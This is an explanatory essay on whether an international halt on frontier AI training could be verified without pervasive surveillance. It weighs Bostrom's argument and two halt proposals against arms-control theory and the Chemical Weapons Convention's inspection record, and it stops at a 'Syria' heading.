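# Can a halt on frontier AI development be verified without pervasive surveillance?

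## The claim that stopping a technology requires watching everyone

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Since 2023 some researchers and campaigners have urged governments to halt that work, mostly because they fear that people could not control a system much smarter than themselves. A halt here means an agreed ban on training or researching AI beyond a stated limit, and it may leave existing models in use. Any halt would need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether each party keeps the agreement. Verification is separate from enforcement, which is the response to a breach.

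One objection to a halt is that verifying it would require a police state. The argument is that software can be copied in seconds and computers are everywhere, so a government could be sure of a halt only by routinely monitoring the general population's communications, movements and computers. Many people would reject such pervasive surveillance even if it made them safer. The objection assumes that stopping a technology requires watching everyone. States have tried to stop technologies before, including by banning chemical and biological weapons through treaties, of which only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

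Spelled out, the claim runs like this:

1. Knowledge of a technology spreads, and nobody can call it back.
2. Once it has spread, almost any small group could build the dangerous thing.
3. A single success would be catastrophic, so a ban that nearly everyone obeys still fails.
4. Therefore the authorities must watch everyone.

The conclusion follows only if building the technology leaves no trace that an inspector could find at a factory, a power line or a customs post. If the work requires a plant the size of a stadium, it is enough to monitor plants of that size.

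### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The main example is Bostrom's counterfactual about nuclear weapons. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Closing physics departments would not keep the method secret for long, and no government could confiscate all the world's glass and metal. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors would accept informant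 networks, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring after a few cities had been destroyed.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means roughly the present world, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody abhors, no mechanism reliably gets states to cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

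Bostrom sees no general remedy for a bomb that is easy to make except extremely effective preventive policing, and he sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" that could provide it. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review whatever looks suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

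Bostrom does not recommend these measures or judge whether their benefits outweigh their dangers. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its will on everyone else, and that a world government in the wrong hands might permanently end political progress.

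The remedy also varies with the danger. Bostrom doubts that watching citizens would help, and thinks it might make matters worse, where only powerful states could do the damage and each has a reason to strike first. States would instead have to constrain one another, with inspections as intrusive as necessary. He names artificial intelligence as one possible source of this danger. Where a weapon depends on scarce materials or instruments, restricting access to them is "a great way" to reduce some threats, and it fails only when they are already widely available. On Bostrom's reasoning, whether a halt on AI needs pervasive surveillance depends on who could build the dangerous system and what they would need to build it.

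### What it takes to build a frontier model

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. It adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs better on its training data or tasks. Developers usually do one very large run first (pre-training) and smaller ones afterwards (post-training). Inference is running the finished model to get answers, as happens when someone uses a chatbot, and it need not involve any further training.

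The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, or FLOP. Frontier runs today exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They use AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors that analysts often count in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the number format common in AI work. At that rate a single chip would need about 32 years to complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so developers run thousands of them together. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising one of the proposals below, put about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI in large data centres that their owners could declare.

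The premise that the technology spreads is true of some parts of AI and much less true of others. A trained model and the code that trained it are files that can be easily copied, while the chips are heavy, expensive objects made in a handful of factories.

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Adam Thierer, 2023) argues against global controls on AI. Writing for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, Thierer argues that drones and other robotic weapons are at least tangible and trackable, whereas digital code is not, and that researchers can do AI work at home on ordinary hardware. Because the same science can serve good and bad ends, Thierer says, regulators would have to monitor scientists in real time to judge everything their work might lead to. Thierer adds that rogue states and groups would ignore the rules anyway, and concludes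 that global surveillance regimes for AI are "both highly unworkable and dangerous".

The point about home hardware, from a 2016 article, concerns AI research in general and describes a frontier training run poorly. Thierer also writes that Bostrom considers mass surveillance worth the sacrifice, but Bostrom does not reach that verdict in his paper. Thierer is right, though, that a regime that tried to control ideas as well as large computations would have to monitor people.

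Some opponents of a pause also argue that enforcing one worldwide would take something like a global government, which might become a permanent tyranny. They see that as a catastrophe on the same scale as the one the government was meant to prevent, and they think a successful pause would be worse than a failed one.

### Two proposals

How much of this applies depends on what a halt would forbid. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation whose researchers think superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably mean human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the United States and China with these limits on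 training:

| Size of the run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report, approval or monitoring |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Report in advance; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; listed techniques only |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, including further training of existing models | Ban |

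The draft sets a low ceiling because Scher and colleagues expect better methods to get more capability out of each operation over time, and they want a margin. The ceiling would forbid repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. People could go on using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

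Any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to pass the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about ten weeks to reach the post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup>, and two years to reach the main ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup>. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule quite easily, and the post-training ban with more time, but training a new model above the main ceiling would take impractically long.

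The draft also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification. To check compliance, governments would use intelligence gathering, whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers. By the draft's estimate, thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues admit that centralised AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers could all serve authoritarian ends. They weigh these risks against the possibility that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, but few others.

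*Plan A* (2026), a scenario by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, would slow and cap AI development without banning it permanently. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments license the buyers of new chips, trace existing chips, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side's auditors may visit. Companies keep training models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together. Development pauses in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives around 2040. Companies would have to publish their AI research. The plan has no world regulator. Rodriguez and Cox write that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified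 the results.

Its authors did consider a complete shutdown. They rejected it because they doubted that governments would agree to one, or that it would last.

Neither proposal is near adoption. As of December 2026, no group of states has agreed to a halt, and there are only voluntary commitments and calls for international oversight. But governments have begun to regulate chips and models piecemeal. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring AI chipmakers to identify their customers, vouch for the physical security of their customers' customers, and submit chips to outside laboratories for testing. Later that year, the US government temporarily banned one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, until the company promised further safeguards against hacking and terrorism.

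### The quarrel over chip rules

Plan A revived the surveillance argument. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a 2026 newsletter post, quotes the writer and technologist Ramez Naam, who thinks the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution (on free speech and on unreasonable searches) and calls them "a recipe for authoritarianism". Naam grants that the plan's intent is the opposite. He also says that evidence of a fast and uncontrollable takeoff in AI would change his mind, so much of the disagreement is about the threat. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, likewise says in the post that the two camps hold incompatible views of how fast AI is moving. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary can still ask what verifying one would involve.

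Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that the rules are ordinary industrial regulation. He contributed some writing to Plan A, so he is not a neutral party. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and submit to inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts about their runs and let someone verify the code. Alexander compares this to how the United States regulates controlled substances, including addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and accept inspections. The system irritates doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and most people never notice the rules. AI chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them.

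The comparison with Xanax works well for factories and less well further down the supply chain. Pharmacies record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors across the state can consult, which is a mild form of monitoring people. Xanax is also legal with a prescription, whereas a halt would ban some training for everyone. In that respect a halt is closer to the ban on cocaine, which Astral Codex Ten itself blames for no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. AI remains more like Xanax as long as frontier training takes thousands of chips from a few suppliers, because inspectors can then limit themselves to the suppliers and the large buyers. If ordinary computers could ever do frontier training, cocaine would be the better comparison.

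Alexander concedes that Plan A has three drawbacks. Chip regulation would go from about average in strictness among American industries to roughly the 95th percentile, by a rough estimate. Governments might have to tax consumer hardware for a while if its production grew enormously. And from about 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run. He calls this ban a real loss of freedom, though one that doesn't require searching anyone's computer. He also worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban but drop the requirement to publish research, which Plan A includes to spread power.

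The 2026 essay *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, published on the forum LessWrong, raises a sharper privacy objection to Plan A. The plan would give governments physical access to the traffic of AI data centres, in readable form. If most business, engineering and politics comes to run through AI, as the plan predicts, whoever can read that traffic can read nearly everything. The plan provides for "zero data retention", under which companies don't store users' questions or the answers. But it caps the computing power with a full guarantee of this at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 billion with no guarantee. According to the essay, nothing in the plan would hold the US or Chinese government to the promise.

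AI differs from the weapons covered by earlier treaties because a data centre, unlike a chemical plant, holds its customers' private information. An inspector with unlimited access to the building would have access to that information too. One of Plan A's authors answered in the comments that the prospects for surveillance are worse under every alternative except a total shutdown, and added that the plan would still work tolerably well without the open-weights ban and with far more inference under zero retention. If so, verifying the deal does not require reading everyone's conversations. Working out how little inspectors could see and still do their job is a separate, hard problem.

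### Facilities, states and people

Much of the disagreement comes from using "surveillance" for three different practices. The first is monitoring facilities through licences, records, meters and visits to registered sites. This burdens companies, but it affects private life only if a site handles private data. The second is opening a state to foreign inspectors. The government gives up some sovereignty and perhaps some military or commercial secrets, but ordinary citizens may never meet an inspector. The third is monitoring people, which is what "totalitarian" properly refers to. It ranges from interviewing a few thousand specialists to making everyone wear Bostrom's tag around their neck.

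Both AI proposals rely heavily on monitored facilities and foreign inspectors. The institute's draft adds some monitoring of researchers, and Plan A could lead to monitoring of AI users if its privacy rules failed. Neither calls for routine surveillance of the general population. The weapons treaties offer some evidence about whether the proposals could succeed without it. That evidence is stronger on inspecting plants and getting states to admit foreigners than on stopping private individuals. Closer surveillance of citizens would not solve the problem of a government that cheats, because that government would not report itself.

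The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Members declare their relevant stocks and sites to an international body in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It has no inspectorate. Thierer points out that the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly developed such weapons on a massive scale.

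## What decides how much inspectors must see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation for failed arms control, fear of cheating like the Soviet Union's, accounts for too little, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side in. But inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns things that would help an attacker. How intrusive a check is depends on how much it reveals, about whom, how often, and whether the host may refuse.

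### A floor and a ceiling

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which, the monitor, wants the other not to arm. The other state can invest in weapons secretly, though each attempt takes resources and may fail. It also chooses whether to stay closed or open up. If it stays closed, the monitor has to rely on spies and on national technical means such as satellites and intercepted signals. If it opens up, the monitor can detect cheating more easily through inspections, reports or overflights, but this access may also improve the monitor's prospects in a war or an arms race.

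Without a deal, the second state stays closed and arms, and the monitor attacks, arms in response or puts up with it. A deal saves those costs, and the monitor can share the savings as a reward for compliance. The second state keeps its word if cheating would cost it more than it stands to gain. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value that the deal saves for the two states together, G is how much better off a cheating state is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. With the invented values S = 1, G = 6, λ = 5 per cent and k = 0.1, the monitor has to detect at least 16 per cent of attempts. If G rises to 9, it has to detect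 about 32 per cent. Detection never has to be perfect, because a state that cheats risks losing a deal that leaves it better off than no deal.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. If the host reveals more than that, the monitor would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Any level of openness between the two will work, but if the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

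Inspectors need to see more if a state could arm quickly, gain a lot by arming or pass the work off as civilian. A state can safely show them less if other secrets sit close to what they are checking. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. To check a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases and look for a small, quick activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

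A state's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that a state without a deal stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, even when everyone knows it is arming.

The secrets in the model belong to governments, and more intrusive inspection means going further into bases and ministries. The model therefore leaves out private citizens, including the customers whose data an AI inspector might see.

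### Iraq, battleships and missiles

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors went to Iraq to find and dismantle its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's work, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping opponents who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved that office or his palaces.

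No level of inspector access could both satisfy Washington and keep Saddam safe, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off. That goes further than their evidence. By their own account, Washington had been trying to remove Saddam for years, so a clean inspection report might not have prevented the invasion.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers and any man of military age was a potential soldier. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused them because they would have exposed how little it had in its stores, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness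 of the cupboard". The powers never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies.

The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, but in the early 1970s they agreed to limits verified by satellite, without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Using American intelligence estimates, Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, find another cause, which is that analysts could by then easily tell Soviet missiles from space rockets. In the early 1960s the two shared boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 the missiles sat in silos and the space rockets had grown larger.

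The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) is the best precedent for AI, because its negotiators reduced what inspectors had to see. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't give Soviet inspectors the same right. Under the final treaty, each side watched one missile plant in the other's country. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

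The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The Americans devised a sensor that could identify departing SS-20s without revealing the design of the permitted missiles. They signed the treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

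These cases make it plausible that the trade-off has blocked agreements, but three settings are too few to show how often it was the main obstacle. Domestic politics matters too. In a later book, which CSIS's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) introduces, Vaynman argues that instability at home can create the conditions for arms control.

A neutral inspectorate should ease the trade-off by telling the other side only whether the host complies. This works only if the host believes that nothing else will leak, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), proposes "demonstrative verification", in which a state tries to prove its own compliance without a negotiated inspection regime. Because the state chooses what to show, a suspicious rival may well remain unconvinced.

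### Where AI sits beside chemical and biological weapons

Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning it has both permitted and forbidden uses. Vaynman and Volpe separate two properties that affect how much of a problem this is for inspectors. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert one version into the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and that exposes more unrelated secrets if the technology is also highly integrated.

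Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapons technologies. They find a "dead zone" in which states almost never reach agreements, where a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. For example, talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from a country's other forces, so states could accept intensive inspections.

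The table places AI twice, because a halt would forbid something different from a ban on military AI.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | High for some finished agents, low for factories | Low in armed forces, high in industry |
| Biological weapons | Low throughout | Low in armed forces, high in industry |
| Military uses of AI | Low | High and rising |
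| AI training above a size limit | High for large sites, low for what they compute | High and rising |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds a stock of it has learned a lot. A factory that could make chemical weapons is more ambiguous, so Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian uses of chemical technology as hard to distinguish. States could still tolerate inspections because a chemical plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Chemical companies had more to lose, and they pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets.

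With biological weapons, even the agent can be ambiguous, because some lethal agents also have peaceful uses. The agents are also microscopic, and Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953 onwards, after the molecular biology revolution. Yet they say that specialised military units handle both chemical and biological weapons, and that both have civilian counterparts throughout the economy. The two should therefore be similar on integration, and they differ only in degree on distinguishability. The scheme thus only partly explains why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological treaty doesn't. Politics also counted against a draft inspection protocol for the biological treaty, which one assessment quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025) criticised for exposing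 too much without verifying enough.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because any sign of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code. They suggest that states regulate the use of such technology instead of its possession. A state could then respond only after the damage was done, which would not address the fear that a single system could cause a catastrophe.

The forecast applies less well to a halt. An inspector enforcing a size limit doesn't need to know whether a model will guide drones or design medicines. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman raise a similar possibility for the interwar years: the powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies might have been able to check such a ban, but it would have sacrificed all the economic value of those vehicles. A halt would also sacrifice civilian benefits to make the rule easier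 to check. The loss is smaller if people can keep using existing models, but supporters of a halt should admit that they are accepting it.

Daley places frontier computing between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is easy to notice because it needs so much power, cooling and networking. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who examines its work closely could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power and how a laboratory runs its most valuable process. A large AI site therefore resembles a battleship when inspectors only need to confirm that it exists, but moves towards the dead zone when they must establish what it is computing.

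### What random visits can catch

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so a treaty may have them choose at random. Suppose it covers N declared sites, v of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n different sites in a year. They can choose those n sites in C(N, n) ways, where C(N, n) is the number of possible groups of n drawn from N. In C(N − v, n) of those groups, every site is innocent. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every violator, so the chance of catching at least one is:

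1 − C(N − v, n) / C(N, n)

With a single violator, this is just n/N. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any particular treaty.

| Declared sites | Visits a year | Violating sites | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 240 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 240 | 10 | about 39% |
| 200 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 2 | about 75% |

With 240 inspections a year across 5,000 sites, a single violator could go about 14 years before the chance of discovery reached 50 per cent. Inspectors would need roughly 800 visits a year to detect 16 per cent of attempts, the rate required in the invented example above. This assumes that every visit to a violating site exposes the violation. If inspectors notice it only half the time, the chance of catching a single violator halves.

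Random visits work much better when the list of sites is short. If an AI treaty covered only the largest data centres, inspectors could visit a good share of them each year. Lowering the size at which owners must declare a site would catch smaller operations, but the same number of visits would then cover a smaller share of the sites.

Undeclared sites are never in the sample. If the only violation is at a secret site, v is zero for the declared list, and these visits have no chance of finding it, even if inspectors go to every declared site every day. Finding a secret site takes other methods, such as intelligence or tracking supplies.

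### How much checking states have accepted

In April 2026, Uppsala University held a two-day research sprint using its database of arms control agreements. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the intensity of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Of its six variables, the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access have the highest weights (2.0 each), followed by whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover (1.5 each). The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means have lower weights.

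START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, scored highest (58.69), followed by its successor New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues don't report a score in their write-up for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would be the most useful comparison here.

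Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones. That fits the prediction in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that states will accept transparency roughly in proportion to the risks they perceive. But Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the many exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Most of the highest-scoring treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which had similar incentives and an equal ability to demand strict checks from each other.

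The scores measure treaties' written provisions and are a poor guide to whether inspectors would catch cheating. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers inspect any station at any time, yet it scores 17.35, slightly below a biological treaty with no inspectorate. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and Wan and colleagues built a tool that lets users adjust them and see how the rankings change.

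*Who watches the watchers* describes another project, which coded 128 agreements from the same database. Agreements that gave inspectors more power also tended to put a heavier burden on the inspected, but they did not strengthen the right to contest a finding to the same degree. Multilateral agreements offered more consultation and weaker inspection than bilateral ones. An AI halt would probably start with the United States and China, and the record of bilateral agreements is more encouraging, but the halt would eventually need other countries that have chips. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) report in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements have no oversight at all. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

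### Better monitoring can leak more

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that replacing inspectors in sensitive buildings with remote sensors would only partly resolve the trade-off, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also draw other conclusions from the same data. Routine reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption, they might reveal when its next model is due. The host also has to worry about what a rival's future systems could extract from stored records.

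Daley describes a loop in which fear of leaks leads the host to restrict data, the monitor becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the host becomes more afraid. Politicians who oppose the agreement can speed up this loop by treating every remaining doubt as fatal. In 1963, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

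In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better monitoring makes it easier to reach the minimum but may also lower the maximum. Their theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. The sensor at Votkinsk suggests that this depends on design, since it gave inspectors the answer to one question and no other information. Daley wants AI monitoring to work similarly and to have a property he calls filterability, which means the host can check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that nobody has shown this to be possible against a hostile state. His objection is serious for any scheme that collects detailed logs and relies on protecting them afterwards. It is weaker against counting chips or buildings, which reveals less to begin with.

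### Whether AI can be inspected at all

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole idea. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change in inventory for an inspector to find. They say states compete over chip-hours, model parameters, engineers and electricity, and assert that none of these are "amenable to inspections or ceilings".

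The legal brief example is a good argument against trying to police how people use a model, but it doesn't show that inspectors can't count chips or measure a power supply. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible of AI's chokepoints, and they want strict export controls on it, including on chips already in circulation. Those controls would also require governments to know where chips are. They cite smuggling cases as proof that enforcement has serious gaps, but they also say that nobody polices the chokepoints rigorously enough, and that proper controls could preserve the West's advantage for closer to ten years than five.

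Export controls have one advantage over a halt, which is that the United States can impose them without China's consent. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an AI treaty and then cheat, as Germany did after the First World War. Yet Coe and Vaynman found that even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that the inspections in Germany had worked. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond.

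## Declared facilities and routine inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for monitoring a large civilian industry. Its inspecting body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has 193 member states, roughly 500 staff and a budget of around €80 million a year. Eight states have declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2025), and inspectors have verified the destruction of all of it. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Much of the inspectors' work is now checking that ordinary chemical plants aren't making new weapons.

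### What companies declare

The treaty bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists. These lists, called schedules, determine what companies have to declare and what inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons and few peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers weapon ingredients and some toxic chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

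A fourth category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The category excludes plants that make only pure hydrocarbons or explosives, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

The quantities below are per year. The inspection thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 and the organic plants come from NACWC's *Thresholds*. The declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 come from UK government guidance (2025), and the counts come from the OPCW's report on 2024.

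| Category | Declare above | Inspect above | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research and medicine | Any declared site | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

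In all, 5,502 sites were declarable and 5,072 were open to inspection, spread over 80 countries.

Each government collects the figures from its own companies and sends them to The Hague. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires national totals for production, processing, consumption, imports and exports. Companies also report what each plant did last year and what they expect it to do next year.

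States' declarations to the OPCW are often late or inconsistent. Only 76 of the 102 states that reported on the previous year did so on time. Exporters and importers both report international shipments, so the OPCW can compare their figures. Of the 807 shipments above the declaration threshold in 2023, 567 (70 per cent) showed a discrepancy. Much of this is probably clerical, but a small diversion would be hard to notice among so many discrepancies.

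### What happens on a visit

Inspectors visit the most sensitive categories most often. In 2024 they went to 39 per cent of Schedule 1 sites, 18 per cent of Schedule 2 sites and 3 per cent of the rest. They choose Schedule 3 and other organic plants partly at random, and are less likely to choose a site they have already inspected. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year for those two categories combined.

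Inspectors give a Schedule 2 plant at least 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. The larger and less sensitive plants get five days' notice and normally a one-day visit. Inspectors follow the chemicals through the plant, from the storage tanks and feed pipes to the outside of the reactors, the control equipment and the waste treatment. They read the relevant records and question staff in the presence of government representatives. They may ask for photographs and samples, which the host's people usually take. The host keeps a share of each sample. According to UK government guidance (2016), the aim is essentially to check that the site's declaration is accurate.

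Within a day of finishing an inspection, the team gives the host its preliminary findings and a list of every sample and copied document it wants to take away. A confidential report follows within ten days, and the host government can attach comments. If a serious doubt remains, the head of the OPCW asks the government to explain, then takes the matter to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states.

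The OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 recorded no "uncertainties", its term for unresolved doubts about compliance. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. Only six involved sampling and analysis; the other 194 relied on records, interviews and what the inspectors could see.

A year of inspections that finds no violations is only modest evidence that nobody is cheating. By the sampling formula, if about 95 of the 4,441 organic-chemical plants were breaking the rules, 137 random visits would have a 5 per cent chance of missing all of them, even if every visit to a violator exposed it. Many years without a detected violation would be stronger evidence, as long as any violations stayed at the same plants. At the 2024 rate, it would take about 32 years to visit every such plant once.

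Even so, the system has gotten rival powers to routinely admit foreign inspectors to valuable commercial plants, which many people think is impossible for AI. China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### What it asks of everyone else

People who neither make nor trade in these chemicals file no declarations and face no inspections, and the OPCW has no power to read their messages or search their homes. Governments must make it a crime for anyone to develop or use chemical weapons, but they can enforce that law with ordinary police work.

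Declarations cover somewhat more than inspections do. Britain's declarations draw on information from universities and government bodies as well as industry, and its national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals have no minimum quantity, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). A small firm that handles a few kilograms may therefore have to file a form. Plant workers may have to answer an inspector's questions, but these obligations fall far short of pervasive surveillance.

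### Syria

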